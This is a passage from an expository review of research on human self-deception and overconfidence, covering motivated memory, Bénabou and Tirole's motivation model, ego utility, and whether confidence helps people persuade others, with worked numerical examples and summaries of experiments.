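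People who restated their beliefs straight away took bad news about as seriously as good news. After a month, good news still affected people's beliefs, but the effect of bad news had faded. Because the bad news did affect beliefs at first, a simple refusal to listen does not explain why its effect faded.

### What people remember a month later

After a month, Zimmermann asked other participants to recall how their three comparisons had turned out. Those with bad news (two or three defeats) were much less likely than the rest to answer correctly. The gap shrank when he paid more for a correct answer. People also remembered bad news better when they knew in advance that he would ask about it.

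Higher pay offered a month later can't change what people stored in memory at the time, so its effect on recall means that some of those who failed to recall bad news for a small reward could have remembered it with more effort. They still had the evidence but weren't using it, which is closer to self-deception than plain forgetting is. The effect of advance warning is harder to interpret, because people who know a question is coming may just try harder to memorise the answer.

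There is also an explanation that doesn't involve a wish at all. People in a good mood find it easier to recall pleasant things, and most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time. Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated Zimmermann's recall test with 294 people in Lyon. Just before the memory question, they showed each person film clips chosen to produce a good mood, a bad mood or neither. If mood were responsible, people who had just watched something sad or frightening should have remembered bad news better than good news. They didn't:

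| | Recalled good news correctly | Recalled bad news correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral clips | 89% | 75% |
| Cheerful clips | 82% | 71% |
| Sad or frightening clips | 88% | 77% |

Only the first of these gaps is statistically significant on its own. But Prati and Saucet also surveyed a representative sample of 753 Americans, who had to remember their feedback for ten days. Of those with good news, 73% recalled it correctly, compared with 64% of those with bad news. Among people whose usual mood was below the median, the figures were 74% and 63%. This gap is significant, so mood is probably not the main explanation. Prati and Saucet add that ruling out mood doesn't prove that a motive causes the gap.

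The effect is smaller than Zimmermann's results suggested. The 14-point gap in the neutral group is less than half the gap he found at the same rate of pay, though about twice the gap he found when he paid more. Three-quarters of the people who got bad news remembered it well. If their beliefs recovered anyway, forgetting can't fully explain why.

People may remember a bad result but misremember how much it should count. Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal (2025), in *The motivated memory of noise*, gave people messages about themselves that were only partly reliable. Among people who received bad messages, those who weren't reminded how reliable the messages were reported them as less informative than those who were reminded. The first group also kept a better image of themselves. A participant in Zimmermann's experiment might similarly remember losing two out of three comparisons but tell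 herself that three comparisons are too few to mean much.

People can invent successes as well as forget failures. Prati and Saucet describe an experiment by Chew, Huang and Zhao in which participants took a test of Raven matrices and saw some of them again months later. They were more likely to forget the ones they had failed than the ones they had solved. They also claimed to have solved some that they had failed or never seen.

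### What an empty memory should tell you

A person who tends to forget bad news can in principle allow for it. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and that she forgets bad news 60% of the time and good news 20% of the time. She knows that she had some feedback and can't remember what it was. The chance that it was bad is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Bénabou and Tirole built this kind of reasoning into their model of self-deception, which Amelio and Zimmermann (2023) describe in *Motivated Memory in Economics*. The model treats a person at two different times almost as two people. The earlier self gets news about her ability and can, with some effort, make it more or less likely that she will remember it. The later self decides how hard to work and is inclined to work less than the earlier self would like, so the earlier self has a reason to hide discouraging news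 from her. But the later self understands this reason, so when she remembers no bad news, she doesn't simply assume there was none.

We can see how much difference this makes by applying the invented forgetting rates to Zimmermann's feedback. With all ranks equally likely at the start, someone who wins no comparisons or one has a 14% chance of being in the upper half, and someone who wins two or three has an 86% chance. If she remembers nothing, there is a 75% chance that the news was bad, so she should put 0.75 × 14% + 0.25 × 86% ≈ 32% on being in the upper half. Someone who ignores her own forgetfulness will stay at 50%. On average, people's confidence that they are in the upper half will be:

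| | Had bad news | Had good news | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember everything | 14% | 86% | 50% |
| Forget, and allow for it | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Forget, and don't allow for it | 36% | 79% | 57% |

When people allow for their own forgetfulness, the group as a whole is no longer overconfident, but some of its members still are. People who have forgotten bad news still think too well of themselves, because other people have forgotten good news and someone who remembers nothing can't tell which kind she forgot. Bénabou and Tirole can therefore say that self-deception works even on someone who knows that she does it. She is harder to fool than a naive person, but knowing that she forgets such facts doesn't let her recover them.

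The model also allows for a person who never passes bad news on to her later self. Her memory is empty whether she had bad news or no news. If she often has no news, an empty memory should worry her only a little.

By the same logic, looking for good memories can be risky. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) analyses a persuader who makes one kind of memory easier to retrieve, such as memories suggesting that immigration is harmful. If the listener still can't think of any, he should conclude that he has few and become more sceptical that immigration is harmful. Likewise, if a friend urges Ellen to think of biology quizzes that went well and none comes to mind, she has more reason to doubt herself than if she had never tried.

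All this describes what people should infer, but evidence from real workplaces and schools indicates that they do so only partly at best.

### Store managers and their bonuses

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) examines feedback with higher stakes than an IQ score in a laboratory. It studies about 230 managers in a chain of food and beverage stores. Every quarter, the company ranked them on profit, sales growth, customer service and a regional manager's evaluation, and the ranking determined a bonus, typically about 22% of basic pay for the quarter. The managers got detailed results each time, and many had been through a large number of these contests.

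The researchers asked the managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would finish in next time. They also asked them to recall how they had ranked in an earlier quarter, whose results had come out about two months before. The company's records showed how each manager had actually ranked.

Huffman and colleagues compared each forecast with what the manager's past rankings would predict. By this measure, 48% of managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident. The average forecast was too high by the equivalent of about ten places in a ranking of a hundred. This comparison deals with Benoît and Dubra's objection better than most surveys can, because the researchers knew the main evidence the managers had. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the others, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be just a hopeful first impression that managers hadn't yet had time to correct.

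The managers might have known something that the rankings didn't show, such as a plan to improve the store. Huffman and colleagues tested this with a model in which managers had whatever private information would best fit their forecasts. That information had to take an implausible form, and the model still didn't come close to fitting the data. A model in which managers misremember past results fit better, and its predictions were statistically compatible with what the managers said.

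The top-performing managers remembered their results quite accurately. The rest made substantial mistakes, mostly in their own favour, and the managers with the most flattering memories were also particularly likely to make overconfident forecasts.

Part of this pattern could arise without self-deception. A manager who finished in the bottom fifth can only misremember his result as better than it was. And someone who has forgotten his result may guess it from his general opinion of himself, so that his overconfidence produces the memory rather than the other way round. But ordinary forgetting should also make top performers remember their results as worse than they were, and they rarely did. Perhaps a top result is more memorable because it brings an extra bonus, but a result at the very bottom should be memorable too.

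Huffman and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with motivated memory but don't rule out other causes. For example, managers might underestimate how informative their results are, good or bad, and so learn too slowly from them. That would help explain why their overconfidence lasts, but not why their memories are skewed.

### Bad memories and good forecasts

A biased memory does not always lead to a biased forecast. Liu and Wang, in *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, surveyed about 300 students in the Chinese city of Baoding who had just taken the entrance exam for high school. The students had to apply before learning their scores, but they could use the answer keys to estimate them. Each could apply to only one of the elite schools, so misjudging the score could lose them a place. They had also taken a mock exam a month before the real one and had been told their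 exact marks.

When asked to recall those marks, 59% of the students remembered doing better than they had. The average error was a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small but consistent with a motive to remember flattering marks. The error was larger for students with worse marks, and in subjects such as history than in maths and science. Yet the same students' estimates of their entrance exam scores were accurate on average, with 48% too high and 49% too low.

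The students' estimates followed the mock marks they remembered and not the ones they had received, so they apparently hadn't looked up their results, which were readily available. Liu and Wang infer that the students formed an inflated estimate from a flattering memory and then lowered it by about 0.12 standard deviations. Students who were less sure of their score lowered their estimates more. Only the top tenth, who were in little danger of missing out, didn't lower theirs.

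On this reading, the students resemble Bénabou and Tirole's later self. They suspect that they flatter themselves and allow for it, without knowing which memory is wrong. Liu and Wang infer this correction from the difference between what the students believed and what they should have believed given their memories and the exam. Nobody observed it directly, and caution about harsh marking alone might produce the same difference.

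### Whether bad news counts for less on arrival

Zimmermann's participants took bad news seriously at first, but its effect later faded. Other researchers disagree about whether people are biased when the news first arrives. Eil and Rao (2011) found that people changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and so did Möbius and colleagues, also with an IQ test. But Coutts (2019), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared news about people's abilities, news about money and news they had no reason to care about, and found no difference in how people responded. In all three cases, they changed their beliefs too little, and more in one direction than the other. A lopsided response to news therefore doesn't prove vanity, since people may respond the same way to news that doesn't concern them.

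Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, looked only at financial news and found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news. On average, people came close to following Bayes' rule, though individuals varied a lot. The bias may not exist, or it may affect only beliefs about oneself. Comparing responses to financial and personal news doesn't easily settle which is true. Drobner and Goerg point out in *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* that people already have strong and often vague opinions about their own intelligence, but none about an unfamiliar gamble. Those prior opinions, rather than what people would like to hear, might explain differences in how they respond.

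Psychologists have had a similar dispute about news about life events such as burglary or cancer. Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, found the supposedly optimistic pattern even for neutral events, which suggests the usual method produces it artificially. Garrett and Sharot (2023) replied in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* that they could not replicate the finding.

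Some of the disagreement may come down to whether people expect to find out the truth. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, gave 200 students in Germany an IQ test and partial feedback on how they ranked in a group of four. He told half of them that they would learn their true rank at the end of the session, and the other half that they never would. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reanalysed his data and reproduced his results. The table shows how much further people moved for each extra place by which the news should have moved them:

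| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Will never learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Will learn it at the end | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Students who were not going to learn their rank did lower their estimates after bad news, by about a third of a place. The 0.08 is small because they did not lower them more when the news was worse. Among these students, those who got bad news also rated the test about a point less important for success in studies and work, on a seven-point scale, than those who got good news. Students who were about to learn their rank showed no such difference.

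Each number in the table is based on only 50 students. When Batmanov and Grigoryeva excluded people who had made basic errors in reasoning about the feedback, several of the main estimates were no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was smaller. The idea is still plausible, since people gain less from a comforting belief that will last only twenty minutes.

People may hold on to a flattering belief even if the comfort lasts only a month. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025) told participants their true rank only after four weeks, and found that participants gave bad news less weight than good news when they first heard it. They also found signs of motivated memory, but only among participants who thought the test revealed something about them. Most feedback in ordinary life is more like this than like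 Drobner's sessions, because people learn the truth eventually but not right away, as Ellen will with her final grade.

### Remembering what one likes to think about

The explanations so far assume that people forget bad news because it would lower their opinion of themselves. Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, suggests more simply that people enjoy thinking and talking about their successes, and that whatever they go over in their minds becomes easier to remember. They may end up with a flattering selection of memories without ever wanting one.

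Conlon asked people to list a set number of school or college classes in which they had done well and a set number in which they had done badly. Each person then discussed three of these classes with a chatbot, either three successes or three failures. Everyone knew that the choice between successes and failures was random. A week later, people remembered 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the others.

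They also had to estimate the chance that a class picked at random from their original list was a success, with a reward for accuracy. Anyone who remembered discussing only successes could have allowed for the fact that successes would now come to mind more easily. Hardly anyone seems to have done so:

| | Successes among classes remembered | Estimated successes on the original list |
|---|---|---|
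| Discussed successes | 63% | 62% |
| Discussed failures | 42% | 45% |

The topics of these conversations were chosen at random. When Conlon asked people what they would prefer to discuss, 45% chose successes, 10% chose failures, and the rest left it to chance. Over half of those who chose successes mentioned enjoying the memory or not wanting to dwell on failure. Others thought a success would be easier to discuss well, which could raise their pay. Conlon had warned half of the participants that they would later earn money for accurate beliefs about the list. Only 3% of those warned mentioned any effect on their memory or beliefs, and the warning didn't change what they chose.

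This is much like Mele's example of Beth, who lingered over her favourite photographs of her father, and it fits his deflationary account of self-deception. It fits Bénabou and Tirole's model less well, because Conlon's participants neither planned the effect nor guarded against it.

Conlon's account could also explain much of what Zimmermann found. Someone who wins all three comparisons will probably enjoy going over the result, and may tell a friend, while someone who loses all three will probably think about something else. The effect of higher pay doesn't rule this out because, as Conlon notes, people who are paid enough will search their memories harder whether or not they had any reason to forget.

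But the list of classes was a poor test of self-protection, because people had been told how many successes and failures to name, and the proportion therefore didn't reflect how clever they were. Conlon chose it for that reason, to show that a belief can look conceited even when holding it does nothing for a person's vanity. The experiment shows that rehearsal is enough to distort beliefs, but people may also forget in order to protect themselves. Rehearsal also doesn't easily explain Drobner's results, since his participants had no time to rehearse.

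Asking people about results from several dates could help tell the accounts apart. In Conlon's model, memories become more flattering as they get older, because people have had more chances to go over the good ones. Huffman and colleagues asked their managers about only one past quarter, so their study can't show whether this happens.

Whether to correct an overconfident person depends partly on why he is overconfident. Reminding a manager of a bad quarter takes away something he has reason to want if he forgot it because confidence makes him happier or keeps him working. But if he has merely spent more time thinking about the good quarters, he never chose to be wrong, and Conlon argues that correcting him would help him.

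## Whether overrating oneself increases effort

Correcting an overconfident manager would harm him only if his overconfidence helped him. The best-known argument that it might is in Bénabou and Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), which argues that people who tend to put off unpleasant work may need to overrate their ability in order to get the work done.

### A potter and her grant application

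Suppose Nadia, a potter, could apply for a grant. The application would take a dull weekend and lower her wellbeing by 40 units. Getting the grant would raise her wellbeing by 100 units some months later. Her chance of getting it is 0.5, so by applying she would lose 40 units and gain 50 on average, and she ought to apply.

But Nadia has present bias, which means she counts immediate effort and rewards in full but all later ones at, in her case, only 0.6 of their value. On Monday this doesn't affect her plans, because the work and the grant are both in the future and she discounts them equally. The grant feels worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 and the work feels like 0.6 × 40 = 24, so she decides to apply. By Saturday morning the dull work is immediate and counts as the full 40, while the grant still feels worth only 30. She puts the work off, and next Saturday she will do the same.

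If Nadia believed her chance was 0.7, the grant would feel worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 42 on Saturday, slightly more than 40, so she would start. Her real chance is still 0.5, so she would gain 10 units on average by doing what she had wanted to do on Monday.

The same belief can also leave her 10 units worse off. If her real chance is 0.3, the application is worth only 30, and she would be right not to apply. But she believes her chance is 0.7, so she spends the weekend on it.

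### When the false belief pays

On Monday, Nadia thinks the application is worth making if her chance is above 40/100 = 0.4. On Saturday, she will make it only if she believes that her chance is above 40/60, or about 0.67. If c is the cost, V the reward and β the weight she gives to later things, overrating herself can help only when her true chance p satisfies

c / V < p < c / (β × V)

If her actual chance of winning the grant is below 0.4, overrating herself can only lead her to apply when it isn't worthwhile. If it is above 0.67, she will apply anyway. Between those values, she has to exaggerate her chance enough to get herself to apply. If her chance is 0.5 and she believes it is 0.6, the grant feels worth 36 and she still puts it off.

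For a person without present bias, β is 1, so both ends of the range are 0.4. If she knows her chance, she will apply exactly when it is worthwhile, so overrating herself can only add applications she shouldn't make.

Nadia can also overrate herself too much. Suppose her chance is 0.5 but she won't know how much effort the form takes until Saturday. She should fill it in if the effort turns out to be 45 and skip it if it turns out to be 55. If she believes her chance is 0.7, the grant feels worth 42 and she gives up at 45. If she is certain of success, it feels worth 60 and she carries on at 55. Bénabou and Tirole show that the best belief is the true chance divided by β, here 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The grant then feels worth 50 on Saturday, its true worth, and she makes the right choice in either case.

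That result assumes that Nadia believes whatever suits her plans and doesn't allow for her own forgetfulness. Suppose an expert's opinion of her pots is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging, and that her chance is 0.8 if it is encouraging and 0.5 if it is discouraging. If she always forgets discouraging opinions and knows that she does, she can't tell on Saturday which kind she heard. She puts her chance at 0.65, the grant feels worth 39, and she doesn't apply in either case. If she had remembered everything, she would have applied after encouragement, for an average gain of 40.

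This reverses if the example changes slightly, so that an encouraging opinion means a chance of 0.9. Forgetting then leaves her estimate at 0.7, so she applies in both cases and gains 30 on average. With a perfect memory she would apply only after encouragement and gain 25 on average. Self-deception therefore helps when a person who distrusts her own optimism will usually do the work anyway, and Bénabou and Tirole find that this is more likely the stronger her present bias.

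Bénabou and Tirole also find that people may deceive themselves even when it leaves them worse off. Each time Nadia hears something discouraging, she may be better off forgetting it, but she would do better overall if she kept to a firm rule of remembering everything. They quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down any fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

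### Whose interest the belief serves

Nadia gains from her mistake only if we judge by her Monday plans. By the weights she uses on Saturday, the false belief makes her give up 40 for something she values at 30. Judging by her Monday plans seems reasonable, since Nadia herself would agree on almost any day except the one when she has to do the work. But it follows only that the belief serves her long-term plans, and someone who thinks the present deserves extra weight need not accept that the belief is good for her.

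Nadia might also have an easier remedy. If she knows that her chance is 0.5, she can promise a friend 15 units of her own money if she hasn't applied by Sunday night. On Saturday, applying feels like a loss of 10 and not applying like a loss of 15, so she applies. She needs an accurate view of her chances to know that the promise is worth making. The case for a false belief is therefore strongest when deadlines, promises and nagging friends are unavailable or don't work.

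Another assumption of the model is that effort does more for able people than for others. Nadia's weekend is worth more if her pots are good. But someone who only has to pass an exam may not revise if she thinks she is clever enough to pass without it. She might do better to underrate herself, like the student who told himself that his past exams had been easy.

### Enjoying the belief

People may think well of themselves just because they enjoy it. *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Köszegi, 2006) models a person who gets "ego utility" from believing that she is good enough for an ambitious activity, such as owning a record shop instead of working in one. She interprets all her evidence correctly but decides when to stop looking for more.

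Suppose half of a hundred people have what it takes to run a record shop. Each can ask as many acquaintances as she likes, and each acquaintance judges her correctly two times out of three. She stops asking as soon as she thinks she probably has what it takes. All fifty able people eventually reach that point. So do twenty-five of the others, because an unable person has a 1/2 chance that favourable opinions will at some point outnumber unfavourable ones. Each of these seventy-five people correctly puts her chance of being able at 2/3, since fifty of them are able. Three-quarters of the group now think they should probably open a shop, though only half of the group should.

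People who overrate themselves don't necessarily try harder. Running a shop would show a person how good she is at business, so if she enjoys thinking she would be good at it, she may prefer not to find out. In Köszegi's model, the more people care about their self-image, the more overconfident they are on average. But if they care about it enough, hardly any of them choose the ambitious option, such as opening a shop. Some who do open one close it after a mildly disappointing year to protect their good opinion of themselves. Others do so badly that they lose that opinion, then keep the shop open too long in the hope of regaining it. Köszegi suggests that a similar fear of finding out may explain why employees who rate themselves well above their colleagues still dislike performance pay.

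In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, from *Optimal Expectations* (2005), people hold whatever beliefs give them the most happiness on average over their lives, counting both the pleasure of looking forward to success and the results of acting on those beliefs. People don't choose these beliefs consciously and don't know that they are biased.

Suppose Nadia has no present bias. If her chance is 0.5, she will apply whether she thinks it is 0.5 or 0.9, and believing the higher figure makes the months of waiting more pleasant without doing her any harm. If her chance is 0.3, applying loses her 10 units on average. She can look forward to the grant only if she applies, so the pleasure would have to be worth more than that loss.

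When people can choose how much to work, slightly overrating themselves does little harm for a different reason. Near the best amount of work, the benefit of an extra hour roughly equals the burden, so working a little too much loses little. Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss but only about doubles the pleasure of the flattering belief. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore expect most people to be at least slightly optimistic, and to be more realistic when a mistake would do more harm.

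In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people who don't procrastinate can gain from overrating themselves, which is impossible in Bénabou and Tirole's motivation model. The theories also differ on false beliefs that don't change what Nadia does. Such a belief can't motivate her, but for Brunnermeier and Parker it is ideal, because she enjoys it without making worse decisions.

Bénabou and Tirole accept that people enjoy thinking well of themselves, but doubt that this is the only reason they value self-confidence. In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (2001), they point out that people also want their colleagues, employees and soldiers to be self-confident, and spend time keeping up their morale. It would be hard to see why an employer should care about employees' confidence if it were only a private pleasure. Köszegi objects that models based on weak willpower often predict pessimism. Someone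 who has trouble resisting unprotected sex would benefit from exaggerating the risk of HIV, and many people do seem to exaggerate it. By the same logic, people should exaggerate their risk of cancer, but they tend to be too optimistic about it.

Comparing how people rate themselves on different tasks could test the two theories. If people overrate their ability mainly where confidence would make them work harder, and underrate it where confidence would make them lazy, Bénabou and Tirole's explanation is the better one. If they overrate it everywhere, they probably just enjoy thinking well of themselves.

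### Telling people how badly they did

Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, tested whether overconfident people work harder. Participants in Bonn used a mouse to drag sliders to the middle of a scale, earning 5 cents for each one they placed correctly. They had to judge the middle by eye, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing. After 20 screens of 11 sliders each, they had placed an average of about 39 of the 220 sliders correctly but thought they had placed about 108 correctly. Of the 176 people in the analysis, 166 were clearly overconfident.

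The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the participants their actual scores. Everyone could do up to 20 more screens and leave whenever they liked. Overconfident people did an average of 13 additional screens if they had learned their scores and 16 if they hadn't. Afterwards, the informed group thought they had placed 23% of the new sliders correctly, while the uninformed group thought they had placed 50%. The true figures were 15% and 16%.

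This is good evidence that correcting an inflated belief can reduce effort. It also counts against the idea that confident people work less because they expect to reach some target sooner. But bad news can be discouraging in itself. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch argue that disappointment played little part, because receiving the news made no significant difference to effort once they accounted for people's beliefs. However, they measured those beliefs after the work, when people's feelings about it could have affected their answers. The experiment also only lowered confidence, so it can't show that raising it would make people work more.

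The experiment also doesn't show that the extra work was good for anyone. An uninformed participant expected to earn about 27 cents a screen but earned about 9. In Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch's model, which has no present bias, people who work more because they overrate themselves are worse off. The experimenters paid everyone in cash at the end of the session, so there was hardly any delay for present bias to act on. These participants may have been more like Nadia with a chance of 0.3 than with a chance of 0.5.

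An employer might still welcome the three extra screens. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch suggest that a firm could withhold accurate feedback to keep an overconfident employee working hard. The firm would then gain from the false belief, and the employee might well lose.

Fischer and Sliwka (2016) came closer to raising confidence by varying the feedback people received about how much they already knew and how good they were at learning. They then measured how much people invested in learning. People with more confidence in their ability to learn invested more. Confidence in what they already knew increased learning among people who knew less than average, but led people who knew more than average to invest less and do worse. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's distinction, since being a good learner makes studying more worthwhile, while already knowing the material makes it less necessary.

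### Entering markets and running companies

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that too many people entered a market in an experimental game when the payoffs depended on skill, but not when they depended on chance. This suggests that the players were probably overrating themselves and not just fond of risk. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch cite other experiments in which overconfident people were more likely to choose to compete, even when they performed too poorly to benefit from it.

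Studies of chief executives have found mixed results. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found that overconfident chief executives distort their companies' investments and make mergers that destroy value. Two other teams found that such executives are more likely to pursue innovations. These studies often count an executive as overconfident if he keeps stock options in his own company when it would be more sensible to cash them in. This measure is indirect, and because confidence wasn't randomly assigned, overconfident executives may differ from the rest in other ways. An innovation can also benefit customers or shareholders even if it wasn't worth the risk to the executive's career.

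People can overrate their willpower as well as their ability. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Malmendier of people who overestimate their self-control. They pay too much for gym memberships and then don't use them enough. Overrating her chance of success helps Nadia because it gets her started on Saturday. But if she overrated her discipline, she would see no need to promise her friend anything, and she wouldn't fill in the form.

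### The children who seemed to learn more

Young children greatly overrate themselves. In *Young children’s overestimation of performance*, Chinese and Dutch children estimated their score on a memory task at 6.38 on average but scored 3.97. Some psychologists have suggested that overrating themselves helps children learn, because a child who expects to succeed will keep trying.

The main evidence comes from *The adaptive nature of children's overestimation in a strategic memory task* (Shin, Bjorklund and Beck, 2007). Before each of several rounds, children in kindergarten, first grade and third grade predicted how many items they would recall. Those who overestimated most in the first two rounds then improved more, or declined less, than the others. Changes in the use of memory strategies generally did not differ significantly between the two groups, which is a little odd if the confident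 children were learning better.

In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 30 children aged six to eight. But the highly overconfident children had started with lower scores, and by the end the two groups recalled about equally well. Hu and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from how researchers had sorted the children.

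To see how this can happen, take two children, Anna and Ben, who both normally remember six words and both predict eight. In the first round Anna is distracted and remembers four, while Ben is lucky and remembers eight. In a later round they both remember their usual six:

| | Predicted | First round | Overconfidence | Later round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
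| Ben | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | −2 |

Anna looks overconfident and seems to improve, while Ben looks realistic and seems to get worse, though neither has learned or forgotten anything. The researchers subtract the first score twice, once from the prediction to measure overconfidence and once from the later score to measure change. A child with an unlucky first score therefore comes out higher on both. More ordinary scores tend to follow unusually low or high ones, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring overconfidence in one round and progress from another, or by randomly choosing which children to make overconfident.

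The Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues manipulated the confidence of 64 children. The children wore a device that supposedly measured their memory from their brain activity. The researchers told half of them that their memory was excellent and the rest that it was poor. This changed the children's confidence, but recall changed by about the same amount in both groups. When the researchers sorted the same children by the 2007 method, the apparent advantage of overconfidence returned. It also appeared in a computer simulation of 1,000 children whose overconfidence had no effect on learning.

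These results remove most of the reason to think overconfidence helped the children in the 2007 study. But with only 32 children in each half of the experiment, Hu and colleagues could have missed a small benefit. They also measured recall, not whether the children would choose to start something difficult or keep at it, which is where Bénabou and Tirole expect confidence to matter. The slider experiment did measure that choice, and it avoids the sorting problem because the participants who learned their scores were chosen at random.

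To test whether people like Nadia benefit from overrating themselves, researchers would need a task that requires effort immediately but brings a reward only weeks later, and a measure of each person's present bias. They could then raise the confidence of a randomly chosen group and compare everyone's final earnings, after deducting an amount for the extra work. If Bénabou and Tirole are right, procrastinators with a fairly good chance of success should benefit, and everyone else should do no better or slightly worse.

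## Whether self-deception helps to persuade others

Overrating her pots might also help Nadia get the grant by making her more convincing if the panel interviews her. If she says her pots are among the best in the country but thinks they are ordinary, the panel may notice that she is lying. She has no lie to hide if she has talked herself into believing what she says.

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. He finds it hard to see what a solitary animal could gain by misrepresenting the world to itself, so he looks for the benefit in dealings with others. He developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel, and their paper *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) describes three gains from self-deception.

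First, a self-deceived person shows fewer signs of lying. In an excerpt in Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Trivers explains that liars tend to be nervous about being caught, and can seem rehearsed if they try to control their nerves. Second, lying takes mental effort, because a liar has to suppress the truth while inventing something plausible. Third, if the panel later finds out that Nadia's pots are ordinary, it will probably forgive a sincere mistake more readily than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers add that unwarranted confidence has social advantages even when no particular lie is involved.

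Experiments can test whether people overrate themselves more when they have someone to convince, and whether this makes them more convincing, but they can't directly show that self-deception evolved to help people persuade others.

### Paid to convince an interviewer

The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele ran two such experiments in Munich for *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). In the first, 288 people spent ten minutes on an intelligence test of Raven matrices, the puzzles Zimmermann also used. The computer compared each person's score with those of three anonymous others. The researchers then told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing other people, in short face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. The rest did not yet know about the interviews.

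Next, everyone privately stated the chance that they were in the top two of their group of four. The payment rule rewarded honesty. The computer drew a percentage at random, and if it was higher than the chance a person had stated, he got a lottery ticket with the drawn percentage as its chance of winning €3. Otherwise he won €3 if he was in the top two. Someone who thinks his chance is 60% but says 80% does worse if the computer draws 70%, because he bets on himself instead of getting a ticket with a 70% chance of winning.

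The second experiment repeated this part with 400 new people. The average answers were:

| | Expected to persuade someone | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Second experiment | 60.8% | 54.4% |

Half of all participants were in the top two of their group, so accurate answers would have averaged 50%. Participants overrated themselves even when they didn't expect to persuade anyone, but more so when they did. They had no audience for these answers and nothing to gain by exaggerating, unlike the socially dominant truck drivers who claimed high IQ scores.

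The first result is only just statistically significant, and stops being so if one person in the comparison group, who put his chance at 5%, is left out. The second result is much more secure. It also helps address the worry that people with €15 at stake may simply have enjoyed looking forward to winning it. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for signs of this, and of a wish to feel less guilty about lying, and found neither. They did find some suggestive evidence that the wish to persuade played a role.

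### Whether confidence convinces

To find out whether confidence made people more convincing, the researchers had to vary it at random. Before the interviews in the first experiment, each contestant saw a ball drawn by computer from one of two urns. The urn for those in the top two held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and the urn for the others held 5 black and 15 red. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but each contestant had a one in four chance of seeing the misleading colour.

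Two contestants who did equally well might both start with 62% confidence. By Bayes' rule, seeing a black ball should raise one contestant's confidence to 83%, and seeing a red ball should lower the other's to 35%. They would then differ in confidence but not in ability, looks or charm.

Each contestant met four interviewers from the comparison group. The contestant said only one sentence, stating how likely it was that he had been in the top two. He could name any figure. The interviewer had a few seconds to study his face and posture. Interviewers then estimated each contestant's real chance of being in the top two, and could win €10 for judging well.

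Among contestants who had performed equally well, those who had seen a black ball got ratings 5.7 points higher. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by 0.32 points. The estimate was still 0.29 after they controlled for the percentage the contestant had stated, so the interviewers seem to have also responded to something in the contestant's manner.

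These are small effects. If expecting an interview raises confidence by 4 to 6 points, and each point is worth 0.32, the contestant's rating goes up by between one and two points. The false belief was also almost free. Under this payment rule, a person who is otherwise accurate and overstates his chance by 6 points loses on average

0.06² / 2 × €3 ≈ €0.005

or half a cent. Outside the laboratory, someone who overrates himself may win a job that he then can't do.

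A bigger gap in the argument is that the experiment did not establish whether the confidence people create for themselves persuades equally well. It found that wanting to persuade makes people more confident and that confidence persuades. But the confidence that impressed interviewers came from a ball that was usually right, so these contestants had good grounds for it. A person who has talked himself into the same confidence may still have doubts, and the doubts may show.

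Trivers's idea also implies that private belief should matter more when the audience is good at spotting lies. In a third of the sessions, interviewers first took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying such as fidgeting and fast breathing. They rated the actual top performers about 14 points higher than the rest, and their ratings did not respond to contestants' private confidence. Taken at face value, this goes against the hypothesis, but Schwardmann and van der Weele put little weight on it. By chance, very few contestants in these sessions had seen a ball of the wrong colour, which makes it hard to separate confidence from ability. Their positive finding therefore rests on the other sessions, which had 96 contestants.

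Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) tested the same chain of steps with people recruited online. Their participants also overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that tended to bring good news, which suggests how they became overconfident. But they persuaded others in writing, so a steady voice or a relaxed face can't explain why confidence helped. Perhaps confident people make bolder claims, which a liar could do too.

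A bold claim doesn't prove that the speaker believes it. Solda describes an experiment by Gary Charness and others in which people stated higher confidence when this would deter a rival from entering a tournament. They may have been bluffing, so the private, paid answers in Munich are more useful as evidence of what people believed.

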